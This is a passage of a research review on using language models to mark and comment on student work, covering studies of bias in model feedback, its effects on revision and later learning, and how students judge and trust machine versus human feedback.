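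To measure the size of these shifts, Tan and colleagues counted how often the 20 most distinctive words for each description appeared. The words for English-language learners made up 4.9% of the meaningful words in comments on unlabelled essays and 8.7% when the pupil was described as an English-language learner. For pupils described as Black, the share rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in those same comments. The examples are better evidence than the percentages that the substance of the advice changed.

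Some of these changes may be what a teacher would want. An instructor who mentions a learning disability presumably hopes for comments that take it into account, and advice to write short sentences may be good. But the essay was the same in every condition, and a student whose comments concern only spelling doesn't learn that the argument lacks evidence. Tan and colleagues studied only the text of the comments, so their results don't show whether pupils would have revised their essays better or worse.

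Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions, and a university lecturer is more likely to leave a name on an essay than to state the student's race.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, examined gender in more detail with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They selected 600 American school essays that contained gendered words. In one experiment they swapped those words, changing "he" to "she" or the reverse, and in another they stated the author's gender in the prompt. They converted the models' comments into numerical representations of meaning and measured how far apart these were.

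In all six models, replacing male words with female ones changed the comments more than the reverse. Stating the author's gender made a detectable difference with the GPT and Llama models but not with the Gemini and DeepSeek models. Among the comments the researchers read closely, those written in response to female cues were more controlling and left the student fewer choices than those written in response to male cues.

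In the word-swapping experiment, many of the gendered words describe people in the essay, not its author. One pupil imagined a woman who is late for work and fixes her hair in a driverless car. Replacing her with a man changes the example, so a different comment might be reasonable. The distance between two comments also doesn't show which is better. The experiment that stated the author's gender avoids the first problem, and it found weaker evidence of bias.

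### Do models prefer text written by AI?

If models favour AI-written text, students who write their own work are at a disadvantage. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small experiment on Estonian school-leaving exams in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays and a GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The same grader gave real pupils an average of 18.2, and human graders gave them about 14. None of the 764 pupils received full marks from both human graders.

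The AI essays may simply have been better. Models write fluent, well-organised prose, and the grader did deduct a point from one essay for spelling. Blind human marks for the same 20 essays would be needed to show how much of the score came from a preference for text like the model's own. Still, the grader gave full marks almost every time, although graders of this type usually avoid the top of the scale.

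Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, provide a comparison with human readers, though for admissions essays rather than coursework. They analysed 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States from 2020 to 2025. According to a commercial detection tool, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited this.

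Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays and judged how likely each essay was to be AI-written. They gave much lower ratings to the essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and for whether an AI-detection tool had flagged the essay. A separate rating, built from an LLM's scores on seven qualities such as grammar and clarity, was also lower for those essays, but by less.

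The smaller penalty in the LLM-based rating is consistent with models being more tolerant of AI-written text. However, the researchers weighted each quality so that the combined rating would predict the officers' own ratings, so the LLM-based rating was not independent of the officers' dislike of AI-written essays.

The study also shows how a preference for or against AI text could lead to group bias. About 69% of international applicants submitted an AI-written essay, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. After ChatGPT was released, essays improved mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most. Readers who penalise AI-written text will therefore penalise international students more often. A grader that rewards polished writing will favour students who used AI over classmates from the same background who did not.

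Labelling a text as AI-written may have the opposite effect. In the Zurich experiments, the models generally responded more favourably to texts attributed to humans than to texts attributed to other AI systems. A model might therefore give an AI-written essay a high mark if it is unlabelled but a lower one if the student declares the use of AI, as some universities now require.

### Bias among human markers

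Human markers also show bias. Tan and colleagues review research showing that teachers, especially white teachers in the United States, give students from minority groups more praise and less substantive criticism, sometimes for fear of appearing racist. Other studies in their review found that teachers expect less of English-language learners and students with learning disabilities, and assume that boys are better at mathematics. The models' comments in *Marked Pedagogies* followed much the same pattern, probably because the models learned from text that people wrote.

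Similar evidence comes from academic publishing. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes research suggesting that bias against authors who are not native English speakers continues even when they use AI to improve their English. Peer reviewers who notice signs of AI use may take them as a clue to the author's country, which may affect how they judge the science.

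Anonymous marking protects students from bias based on their names, whether the marker is a person or a model. It does not prevent bias based on writing style. Slang lowered the marks Llama gave, and it may lower lecturers' marks as much. The most direct way to compare lecturers with models would be to give both the same relabelled and rewritten essays, with the same rubric and the same instruction to ignore style, and measure whose marks changed more.

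A model could harm students more than human markers do, even if its marks were equally biased. Prejudices that differ between human markers even out over a degree, but a model used in every module would repeat the same penalty. If it took off two points for non-native phrasing each time, a student's average would fall from 61 to 59, and their degree from a 2:1 to a 2:2.

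## Does machine feedback on written work help students improve?

An accurate comment on an essay can still leave the student no better at writing essays. Suppose a student receives a machine-generated comment that their psychology essay on sleep and memory describes an experiment without explaining how it rules out other causes. The comment improves the essay only if the student reads it and revises well, perhaps by adding a paragraph about the control group. If the student has also learned something, their next essay should explain how its experiments rule out other causes, even though it is on another topic and they received no comments on the draft.

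Researchers often report only one or two of four outcomes (students read the comments, act on them, produce a better revision, or later do better work without help) and call the result an improvement. Software logs can show that a student opened the comments and then edited the work, but not that the comments prompted the edit. A better revision shows that the student could use the comments but, as with hints on code, only later work without help can show whether the student learned from them.

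Many of these trials report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If a class's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *d* of 0.5 is a five-point difference, or half a degree band.

### Whether students get comments at all

TAs in large courses often mark work without commenting on it. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested whether machine-drafted comments would lead TAs to comment more often. Their experiment ran in autumn 2025 in an upper-level machine learning course at a private American university, with 11 TAs and 88 students. The TAs had to mark every homework answer, but could choose whether to comment on it.

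After a TA marked an answer, a browser extension showed either a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini or nothing. The TA could send, edit or ignore the draft. The researchers randomised which students' answers came with drafts, and one TA marked all the answers to any given question, so differences between TAs can't explain the result.

TAs commented on about 32% of answers when they had a draft, compared with about 22% when they didn't. They also spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer per answer on the commenting stage when they had a draft, or about four hours over the 1,410 answers with drafts. Part of the extra time went on writing comments they would otherwise have skipped, and some TAs mentioned having to proofread the drafts.

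The drafts raised the number of comments on all four homework assignments, but TAs commented less as the semester went on, with or without drafts. The share of comments that used an available draft fell from 60% on the first assignment to 34% on the last. One TA described giving up on reading the drafts near the end of the semester, when the priority was to finish marking.

The extra comments do not seem to have lowered quality. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which came from the group with drafts. They preferred the comment from that group in 62% of pairs and the other comment in 4%, and had no preference in the rest. Students rated the two kinds almost identically for usefulness (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5), though they rated only 468 comments. Mahinpei and colleagues did not measure whether students acted on the comments or did better afterwards. One TA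 saw no point in commenting on correct answers, believing that students with full marks don't read the comments.

### Whether students act on the comments

*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what students do with machine comments, covering 13,037 students in 70 course offerings. It uses records from RiPPLE, a learning platform where students write study materials for their classmates, such as multiple-choice questions, worked examples and flashcards. These items are shorter than essays. Classmates rate each one out of 5, and other students then practise with them.

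The University of Queensland team compared three ways of offering help on a draft, one per semester:

| | Comments shown | Help on request | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semester | First, 2025 | Second, 2025 | First, 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Students | 3,723 | 3,951 | 5,363 |
| Estimated uptake | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Estimated edits per item | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
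| Estimated peer rating (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

Uptake here means the student edited the item after receiving comments or help. When the system only showed a list of strengths and suggestions, students usually went on to the next step, a short self-assessment, without editing anything.

In the second semester, the system gave feedback only if students clicked an icon to open a chat with the model, which they did for about 1% of items. They edited only 32 of 15,548 items after asking for help. The 0.1% therefore doesn't mean that students ignored comments, since most of them received none.

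In the third semester, the system showed students comments, asked them to pick the suggestions worth pursuing, and opened a chat about those. Students could skip these steps, but they chose at least one suggestion for 63% of items. They still left about seven in ten items unedited.

Each cohort used a different arrangement, so any difference in their results could be due to the arrangement or to something else that changed between semesters. The students and the mix of courses were different. Students may also have become more used to working with AI by 2026, and the guided cohort had a newer model, which may have written better comments.

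The team also counted uptake differently in the two versions. When the system only showed comments, an edit had to come immediately after the student read them to count, but in the guided version any later edit counted. This favours the guided version, though students using it also made about two and a half times as many edits per item, a measure that depends less on when they made the first edit.

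The evidence on quality is weaker. Peer ratings were 0.14 points higher with guided choice than with comments alone. But the cohort that hardly ever asked for help also outscored the cohort that saw comments, by 0.05 points, which the model's help can't explain. Other differences between cohorts can therefore produce a gap more than a third as large. Ratings were also missing for 23% of the guided cohort's items, compared with 4% in each of the other two.

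The firmest result is that students almost never used the chat icon, because differences between cohorts could not plausibly explain a fall in uptake from 14% to 0.1%. If a university adds an optional assistant to its course software and leaves students to find a use for it, very few of them may use it.

Requiring students to assess the comments they receive is another way to make them engage. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 short pieces in which 283 Estonian bachelor's students obtained AI comments on their own essays and assessed those comments. Students found the comments helpful more often than not. About a tenth found them unhelpful, and this became more common towards the end of the semester. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the comments improved the essays.

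### Whether the revised work is better

The best evidence on revised university essays comes from a trial in which TAs decided which machine suggestions students would see. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. They built a tool called FeedbackWriter and tested it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The course had 354 students in 11 sections, each with its own TA. Students wrote two essays applying economic ideas to real events, and submitted a revision of each after receiving comments on a draft.

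The researchers randomly assigned the TAs, along with their sections, to write comments with or without FeedbackWriter's suggestions on the first essay, and swapped the groups for the second. All the TAs had the same detailed rubric and a bank of comments from earlier semesters.

For each rubric item, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The comment boxes started empty, so a suggestion reached the student only if the TA inserted it. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to ask guiding questions without giving away the answer. In one pair of examples, students confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded. The TA without suggestions only stated the correction, while the TA with suggestions asked the student to explain the difference and recommended drawing a graph.

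After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, Lu and colleagues found that revisions scored 5 percentage points higher when the TA had suggestions, equivalent to meeting about two more rubric items. They report an effect size of *d* = 0.50, but 5 points is only about 0.3 of the standard deviation of the revised essays' scores, which was 17 points. Their figure presumably uses the smaller standard deviation that remains after the adjustments.

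A more serious concern is that GPT-4o scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. Lu and colleagues preferred its scores because marks varied too much between TAs and the TAs' marks on first drafts were only provisional. An expert who checked 60 of the essays agreed with 85% of GPT-4o's judgements, which is reasonable support for the scores in general.

The check, however, doesn't fully resolve the problem. If GPT-4o wrongly judged that a point was missing and the student rewrote the passage to suit the resulting comment, GPT-4o would probably give credit for the change. Some of the gain may therefore come from students satisfying the model whose judgments led to the comments. Having people mark both groups' revisions blind would show how much.

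Students in the FeedbackWriter group also received more feedback. Their TAs wrote an average of 286 words per essay, against 157 without suggestions, and left about 15 comments on first drafts of the second essay, against 7 or 8. The trial can't show whether students revised better because the comments were better or because there were more of them. TAs spent about the same time per essay with or without suggestions, so the suggestions increased the feedback without reducing the work, as in the machine learning course.

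The TAs' selection may itself have been valuable. Lu and colleagues cite a study of students who received comments on their academic writing without knowing the source. The students rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments but fewer than 20% of their instructors', so low uptake can be a sign of good judgement. The Michigan trial doesn't show how much the TAs added, because no group received GPT-4o's comments directly.

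Trials of comments that go straight to students have mostly used weaker comparisons. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a school trial in which 459 Grade 10 pupils learning English wrote argumentative essays. Those who received LLM comments revised their essays better than those who received no feedback (*d* = 0.19). A teacher's comments might have helped as much or more.

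In another trial, 269 German trainee teachers wrote a reasoned judgement of a fictional teacher's recommendation. According to *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), ChatGPT's comments led to better writing than comments by human experts. But the experts' comments were fixed texts, not tailored to what each trainee had written. The trainees spent longer on ChatGPT's comments and wrote longer answers, possibly because the tailored comments held their attention.

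### Whether later unaided work is better

Most trials that later tested students without help found no clear gain from machine comments. The day after each revision was due, the Michigan students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economic ideas in the essay. Graders who didn't know each student's group marked the quizzes. Scores averaged 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without it, but the second quiz was much harder than the first and made up a smaller share of the FeedbackWriter scores, which alone would produce a gap of about three points.

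In Lu and colleagues' adjusted analysis, the FeedbackWriter group scored 0.7 points lower on the quiz, a difference that chance could easily explain. The analysis held revision quality constant, which would hide any learning that came from revising better. But by its estimates, a revision scored five points higher was associated with only about half a point more on the quiz, so the overall effect would still be close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since revising an essay may involve using a given idea only once.

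In the school trial, pupils later wrote an essay on a new topic. Those who had received LLM comments did slightly better (*d* = 0.13). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not much smaller than the 0.19 for the revisions, so the trial is compatible with either a small lasting benefit or none.

In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, Ahmad, Ravi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of practice exams in an introductory biology course with 1,002 students, using course exams as the outcome. The practice questions were multiple-choice, but students also had to explain each answer in writing and say how confident they were. Depending on the condition, they then learned only whether they were right, got links to the relevant textbook sections, or received a comment from GPT-4o that took account of their explanation and confidence.

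The type of feedback made no significant difference to performance on any of the three midterms. The system was used by 541 consenting students for the first midterm and by between 342 and 413 for the second and third, so a large effect would probably have shown up. Students rated the system 4.1 out of 5, and 82% felt more confident about the topics they had practised.

In interviews and surveys, students said that having to explain their answers and rate their confidence helped them, and that they used the same habits in the real exams. Every group had to meet this requirement, including the one without detailed feedback, so the trial couldn't show whether the requirement raised scores.

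*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that also found no difference in learning between machine feedback and educators' feedback. Participants answered practice questions on designing online lessons. One group received GPT-5's comments on their answers, with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional audio explanation. The other received text that experienced educators had written in advance, with a link to the full set of slides.

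Both groups scored higher on the final test than on the initial one, with no significant difference between them. The GPT-5 group was more satisfied (4.46 against 4.19 out of 5). It trusted the feedback about as much as the other group did (4.24 against 4.11), although participants knew whether a person or an AI had written it.

The researchers recruited the 197 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, rather than from a single course, and paid them 14 dollars for a session of about an hour. All were enrolled at American colleges or universities, but their average age was 32.5, and they had no grade at stake. The final test repeated the questions from the initial one in the same session. Without a group that received no feedback, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The lack of a significant difference between the two kinds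 of feedback also doesn't prove that they work equally well, since a trial of this size could miss a modest advantage for either.

The trial best suited to testing whether improvement lasts is reported in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026). Ates randomly assigned 48 sections of first-year science courses at four universities to one of four kinds of feedback. Students wrote three short scientific arguments over about six weeks and revised each one after receiving feedback. The final analysis included 1,176 students.

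In the peer group, two classmates commented on each draft. In the direct AI group, GPT-5 commented as soon as a student submitted a draft. Students in the reflective group first assessed their own draft against the rubric and then saw GPT-5's comments. Students in the hybrid group assessed their own draft, received comments from two classmates and GPT-5, and wrote a short memo explaining which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected. GPT-5 had instructions not to rewrite anyone's text.

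In week 10, about two weeks after the last revision, students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision and without AI. The table gives averages adjusted for differences between students, on a scale from 4 to 16.

| Feedback | Gain from draft to revision | Score on later unaided argument |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 directly | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
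| Self-assessment, peers and GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who got GPT-5's comments directly improved their drafts more than students who got peer comments. Their average on the later argument was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups scored about the same on a separate test of the science concepts. If only the revisions had been measured, direct AI comments would have seemed to work better than peer comments.

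The peer group may have had an advantage on the later task because its students also reviewed classmates' drafts, which gave them practice in judging an argument. Mihaylova and colleagues saw a similar split between early help and later success in their programming course, though they couldn't rule out that weaker students had received more comments.

Students who assessed their own drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments did better than the direct AI group on both the revision and the later argument. On the later argument, their advantage over the direct AI group was *d* = 0.39, and the hybrid group's was *d* = 0.48. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was wider among students who were initially less skilled at using feedback.

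An experiment on writing with AI, rather than getting feedback on a draft, also suggests that how students use the help matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on unaided tests immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students who choose to use AI as a tutor may be more motivated to begin with, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between Ates's randomised groups.

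Ates's reflective and hybrid groups also did more work than the direct AI group, and the extra effort may have helped them as much as the order of the steps. No group in the trial assessed its own drafts without also receiving comments from GPT-5, so the later gains could have come mostly from the self-assessment.

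## How do students respond to machine marks and feedback?

A student can dislike the idea of machines marking essays, rate a machine's comments above a tutor's without knowing who wrote them, and trust those comments less after learning the source. Researchers usually study one of these reactions at a time, so one study can find that students prefer AI feedback and another that they oppose AI marking, and both findings can be true of the same class.

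### Opinions of the idea

Few national surveys have asked students about AI marking. The best-known British figure comes from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), a report by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, on a poll of 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024. The printed question was "Would you put in more or less effort for AI-assessed exams?" Thirty-four per cent said they would put in more effort, 29% less and 27% the same, and 10% were unsure. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of nearly five points in a sample this size, so the poll is only weak evidence that more students would increase their effort than reduce it. Students at the research-intensive Russell Group universities were the most likely to say they would put in less effort.

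The question was about effort, not approval. A student might work harder for a machine because they respect its judgement or because they fear it will miss a good but unusual argument. The question also did not distinguish between exams marked only by a machine and exams where a machine assists a person.

The next year's report, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), has no figures on AI marking. But 94% of the 1,054 undergraduates polled had used generative AI to help with assessed work, so most students who object to AI marking use AI themselves. Thirty-five per cent said the risk of false results made them less likely to use AI for their studies.

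Jim Dickinson, an editor who covers student affairs, writes in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. He gives that answer little weight because such questions leave out the kind of marking, whether a person takes part, and what else the university could do with the money.

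OpRaise held nine focus groups, each about an hour long, with 11 students and 14 staff. Some of the students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One from Manchester Metropolitan said that getting terrible AI feedback on an essay they had worked hard on might feel as if nobody "of importance" had received it. A Cambridge student said, by contrast, that a conversation with a lecturer about an essay makes a student want to do better. Neither was complaining about accuracy, and even perfectly accurate AI marking would not give the first student a human reader.

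The groups were also already distrustful. Staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs, and students were unsure whether universities offered value for money. Some participants agreed that people might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". But the specialised tool was also described as highly reliable and able to give extensive feedback, so it is unclear how much of the extra confidence would come from dropping the word "AI".

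Eleven students are too few to show how common these views are, but other British interviews suggest similar ones. *Students find AI feedback useful but not personal enough to trust* (2026), published by Student Voice, a company that sells software for analysing student comments, summarises a study by Rose and colleagues (2026) of students' views on generative AI in feedback. The students in that study discussed how universities might use AI and did not compare real comments.

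### Ratings without knowing the source

A fair test of the comments themselves has to hide who wrote them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, hid the source from 82 psychology undergraduates at a British university. Each student saw three sets of comments on their own answer to a statistics problem: one written by a TA, one written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the question and a model answer, and one in which Claude revised the TA's comments.

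Students rated each set of comments from 1 to 5 on terms that the researchers grouped as usefulness, objectivity and genuineness (how authentic and sincere the comments seemed). The students then guessed the source of each set, learned the answer and rated the sets again on all three qualities. This time they also rated each source's credibility, meaning how trustworthy, reliable and ethical they thought it was.

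| Average rating (1 to 5) | Claude | TA's comments revised by Claude | TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, source hidden | 4.12 | 4.03 | 3.17 |
| Usefulness, source known | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.25 |
| Objectivity, source hidden | 4.11 | 4.07 | 3.31 |
| Objectivity, source known | 4.01 | 4.08 | 3.39 |
| Genuineness, source hidden | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.19 |
| Genuineness, source known | 3.67 | 3.84 | 3.32 |
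| Credibility of the source | 3.28 | 4.04 | 4.18 |

With the source hidden, students rated Claude's comments almost a full point more useful than their TA's, and also more genuine. However, the TAs were hurried, with about 30 students each, and the researchers had only arranged for them to write at least two or three lines per answer. Each problem also had a single correct solution, which suits a model. A tutor's careful comments on an essay would be harder to match.

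Human feedback did better in other studies. *AI or Human* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 457 students at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Students who did not yet know the source saw no difference between human and AI comments in quality or friendliness, according to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024). In China, Le and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that 87% of 114 university students preferred human feedback to ChatGPT's. Much of the variation probably comes from how good the human feedback was, since an instructor with time to write a full page gives better feedback than a TA writing three lines.

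### Telling the two apart

Students in the British experiment were poor at recognising machine comments. Of the 82 students, 32 picked out Claude's from three sets, and guessing would have given about 27. Students who had used AI in their education for longer did better. The researchers had chosen Claude over GPT-4o because its comments matched the TAs' more closely, which may have made the task harder.

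At EPFL, where students had only two sets to choose between, 274 of the 457 (60%) guessed correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This would happen if one student in five recognised the machine's comments and the rest guessed. Students found telling the sets apart easier on coding projects than on short logical proofs. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) also found that students could not identify the source of comments in language learning, although a few features of the comments revealed it.

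Length is the most obvious clue that a model wrote the feedback, since models usually write far more than human markers. OpRaise found that focus group participants struggled to tell model comments from human ones once they were the same length. When participants learned the source, they disagreed about which was better. Some argued for longer, more detailed feedback, while others said it might put students off.

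Long feedback can cover everything without making clear what matters most. *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (2025), a University of Technology Sydney summary of a large Australian survey, notes that generative AI can produce extensive description and summary but that teachers are better at identifying the specific issues to improve. A tutor who writes only "your second study doesn't test your claim" has chosen what the student should fix first, whereas a student with 900 words of machine comments has to choose alone and may not know enough to do it.

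### After students learn the source

In the British experiment, learning that Claude had written the comments lowered students' rating of their genuineness from 4.11 to 3.67, a drop of 0.44 on a four-point span. This was the only clear change, as the ratings for usefulness and objectivity fell by only 0.09 and 0.10 points, both small enough to be chance. Even after the drop, students rated Claude's comments as more genuine than the TA's.

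Students ranked the sources in nearly the opposite order for credibility, however. They gave the TA 4.18 and Claude 3.28, although they had just rated Claude's comments as more useful. The two ratings are compatible because students were judging the comments in one case and their author in the other. A student can learn more about a chi-square test from Claude's paragraph than from a TA's two lines and still trust the TA more on the next assignment.

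The Swiss experiments found a broader shift. Once students knew the source, they either lowered their score for the AI comments or raised it for the human ones, EPFL reports. Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, found the same pattern among 472 students, across genders, fields and levels of study. The two papers describe very similar designs and samples, so they may share participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

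In the earlier Swiss paper, students who guessed the source correctly preferred the human feedback, and those who guessed wrongly tended to rate the AI feedback higher. Students' preferences could easily have shaped their guesses, so this doesn't show that people who can recognise AI writing like it less. Glessmer (2025), a university teaching specialist, explains in the blog post *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026) on “Who Gives Feedback Matters”* that most students in the later paper attributed whichever feedback they thought better to the teacher. A student who does this will guess correctly when the human comments seem better and wrongly when the AI comments do, even if they can't recognise AI writing.

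In *Can students judge like experts*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) make the strongest case that the shift is a prejudice. They assessed 979 pieces of feedback against a rubric for teaching quality and found the AI and human feedback comparable, but the ratings of 472 students depended more on their opinion of the source than on the quality of the comments. Glessmer points out that few students mentioned advice on how to learn, although many of the comments contained some, while about one in five discussed the correction of specific mistakes.

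Some of the shift seems sensible. Students learning a subject often can't check whether a comment is right, so knowing who wrote it is useful evidence. The fall in genuineness scores may be reasonable too. If students take "sincere" to mean that someone meant the praise, a lower score for a program corrects their earlier assumption that a person wrote it. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) reports that instructor feedback led to greater score improvements than AI feedback in a Java programming course, so a preference for the instructor's comments can be well founded.

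Students did not penalise comments that a TA wrote and Claude revised. The comments' genuineness score barely changed, from 3.82 to 3.84, and students rated the source nearly as credible as the TA alone. Claude produced the final wording in this experiment, though. Students were giving credit for a person's involvement, and they could give the same credit to any comments labelled as involving a person, even if that person had checked very little.

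Disclosure also seems to matter less when students have no other feedback to compare with their own. The paid online volunteers who knew the source of their feedback trusted GPT-5's about as much as educators', but each saw only one kind. The British and Swiss students saw a teacher's comments beside the machine's, which is a stronger reminder of what they might lose.

### Useful feedback that students trust less

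The Australian survey by Henderson, Bearman and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Glessmer's *How and why do students use GenAI feedback* (2025), had responses from about 7,000 students, half of whom had used generative AI for feedback. Of those, more than four in five found both AI and teacher feedback helpful, but nine in ten called teacher feedback trustworthy and only six in ten said the same of AI feedback.

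At least one in five of these users must therefore have found AI feedback helpful without considering it trustworthy. That makes sense for advice students can ignore. A student can try a chatbot's suggestion to move a paragraph and judge the result, but has no comparable way to test a mark of 58.

These students had also chosen to ask an AI, so trust might be lower among the half who had not. They were mostly judging AI feedback as an addition to their teachers' feedback, not a replacement for it, so their answers don't show whether they would accept an AI's mark on a finished essay.

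In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) surveyed 27 students about marks as well as comments. They used ChatGPT to grade final projects from an undergraduate programming course at North Carolina State University, with the same rubric as the TAs. Students saw ChatGPT's marks and feedback after they had received the TAs'.

The students rated the AI grading on a five-point scale, giving it 4.2 for fairness, 4.12 for clarity and transparency, 4.08 for consistency and 4.03 for trust. Yet 60% thought the TA's feedback fairer and 55% trusted it more, while 57% found the AI's clearer and more transparent. These results don't conflict, because a student who gives the AI four out of five for fairness may give the TA five.

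Self-interest doesn't explain the preference for TAs, since ChatGPT had generally given higher marks, though some students did badly. One team was confident it had met most of the requirements, but ChatGPT marked many of its features as missing and gave it 29 out of 68. The sample is also very small. Sixty per cent of 27 is about 16 people, so each person changes the figure by nearly four points. And because the TA's mark was already final, respondents were rating machine marks that could not affect their grades.

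### Practice and exams

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) asked students whether they would want a machine to grade their exams, and tested whether explaining the grader changes students' views of it. The students were taking an introductory computing course for non-specialists at a large American public university. They described in plain English what a piece of code does, and GPT-4 marked each description and suggested improvements.

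The researchers randomly assigned 81 students to receive an explanation of the grader and 74 to be told only that it was AI. For the first group, they explained how they had tested the grader on earlier students' answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it judged meaning instead of looking for key words. Earlier research had found that many students believed it looked for key words. Students took a short quiz on the explanation, and each exercise showed the grader's accuracy on that question.

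Afterwards, students rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Statement, shortened | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback helped me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I am satisfied with the experience | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| I would like it for feedback before exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
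| I would rather wait a week for a human | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The explanation raised students' opinion of the grader's accuracy but had no clear effect on anything else. The difference in accuracy ratings may mean little, because students had just read that the grader was accurate. The researchers also compared the groups on nine statements, which gave up to about a one-in-three chance of at least one statistically significant difference even if the explanation had no effect.

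Both groups were slightly keener on the grader for exam preparation than for exams, by 0.29 points with the explanation and 0.11 without. The average student was mildly in favour of both uses. Students were more cautious in their written comments. Some of the 97 who answered the open questions accepted the grader for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted.

Students may have found machine grading of exams more acceptable because the course already used an older autograder, staff checked its exam marks, and students could appeal to staff if they thought it had made a mistake. Students who accept machine grading under those conditions might reject it where the machine's mark is final.

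The task was also simple. Orgill and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of a GPT-based grader for mathematical proofs, a harder task. That grader was about as accurate as human graders, and students who used it scored 11% better, but only about half said they were satisfied with it. Students' trust may depend on how hard the task seems for a machine, as well as on how well the machine does it.

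### Why some students prefer the machine

Speed is the most obvious attraction. In the American experiment, a third of the students who commented on how the grader could help them mentioned fast feedback, and one pointed out that it works late at night, when nobody else is available to answer. But when students were asked whether they would wait a week for a human grader, the averages were almost exactly zero, which means they were evenly divided. Orgill and colleagues describe this as a preference for immediate feedback, but the figures don't support that.

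Clarity is a good argument for machine grading, because many students get a mark with little explanation. Several of the North Carolina students liked receiving separate notes on each part of the rubric, and one thought the AI's grading fairer because it cited specific examples in the code when it deducted points. Such reasons give students something specific to dispute. But in the American experiment, 16 of the 97 students who described a bad experience or said they had none found the feedback unclear, and 27 called the grader too strict.

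Asking a machine is also less embarrassing. The Australian students saw AI feedback as less risky than teacher feedback, according to Zhang and colleagues, and an American student wrote that the grader helped them approach the questions without feeling "so afraid and clueless". This advantage applies mainly to formative work, where a chatbot's feedback on a draft has no consequences. Students would have more to fear if the same program later set the mark.

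Some participants in the OpRaise focus groups saw AI as a remedy for the subjectivity of human marking. Kay and colleagues also cite research in which students considered AI evaluators fairer than human ones under certain conditions, particularly when the process was transparent. A machine that treats every essay alike does remove the luck of getting a strict or tired marker, but a student's degree band could still depend on which product the university had bought. The three models in OpRaise agreed on the band for only 56% of essays.

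### Why others object

Many of the students' objections concern context. EPFL's researchers often heard that the AI "doesn't know me as a person" and sees only what is in the system. A North Carolina student preferred TAs because they "understand my effort and improvement". In the research that Kay and colleagues review, students doubt that a model can understand nuance, creativity or a discipline's conventions, and ask who is accountable when it makes a mistake.

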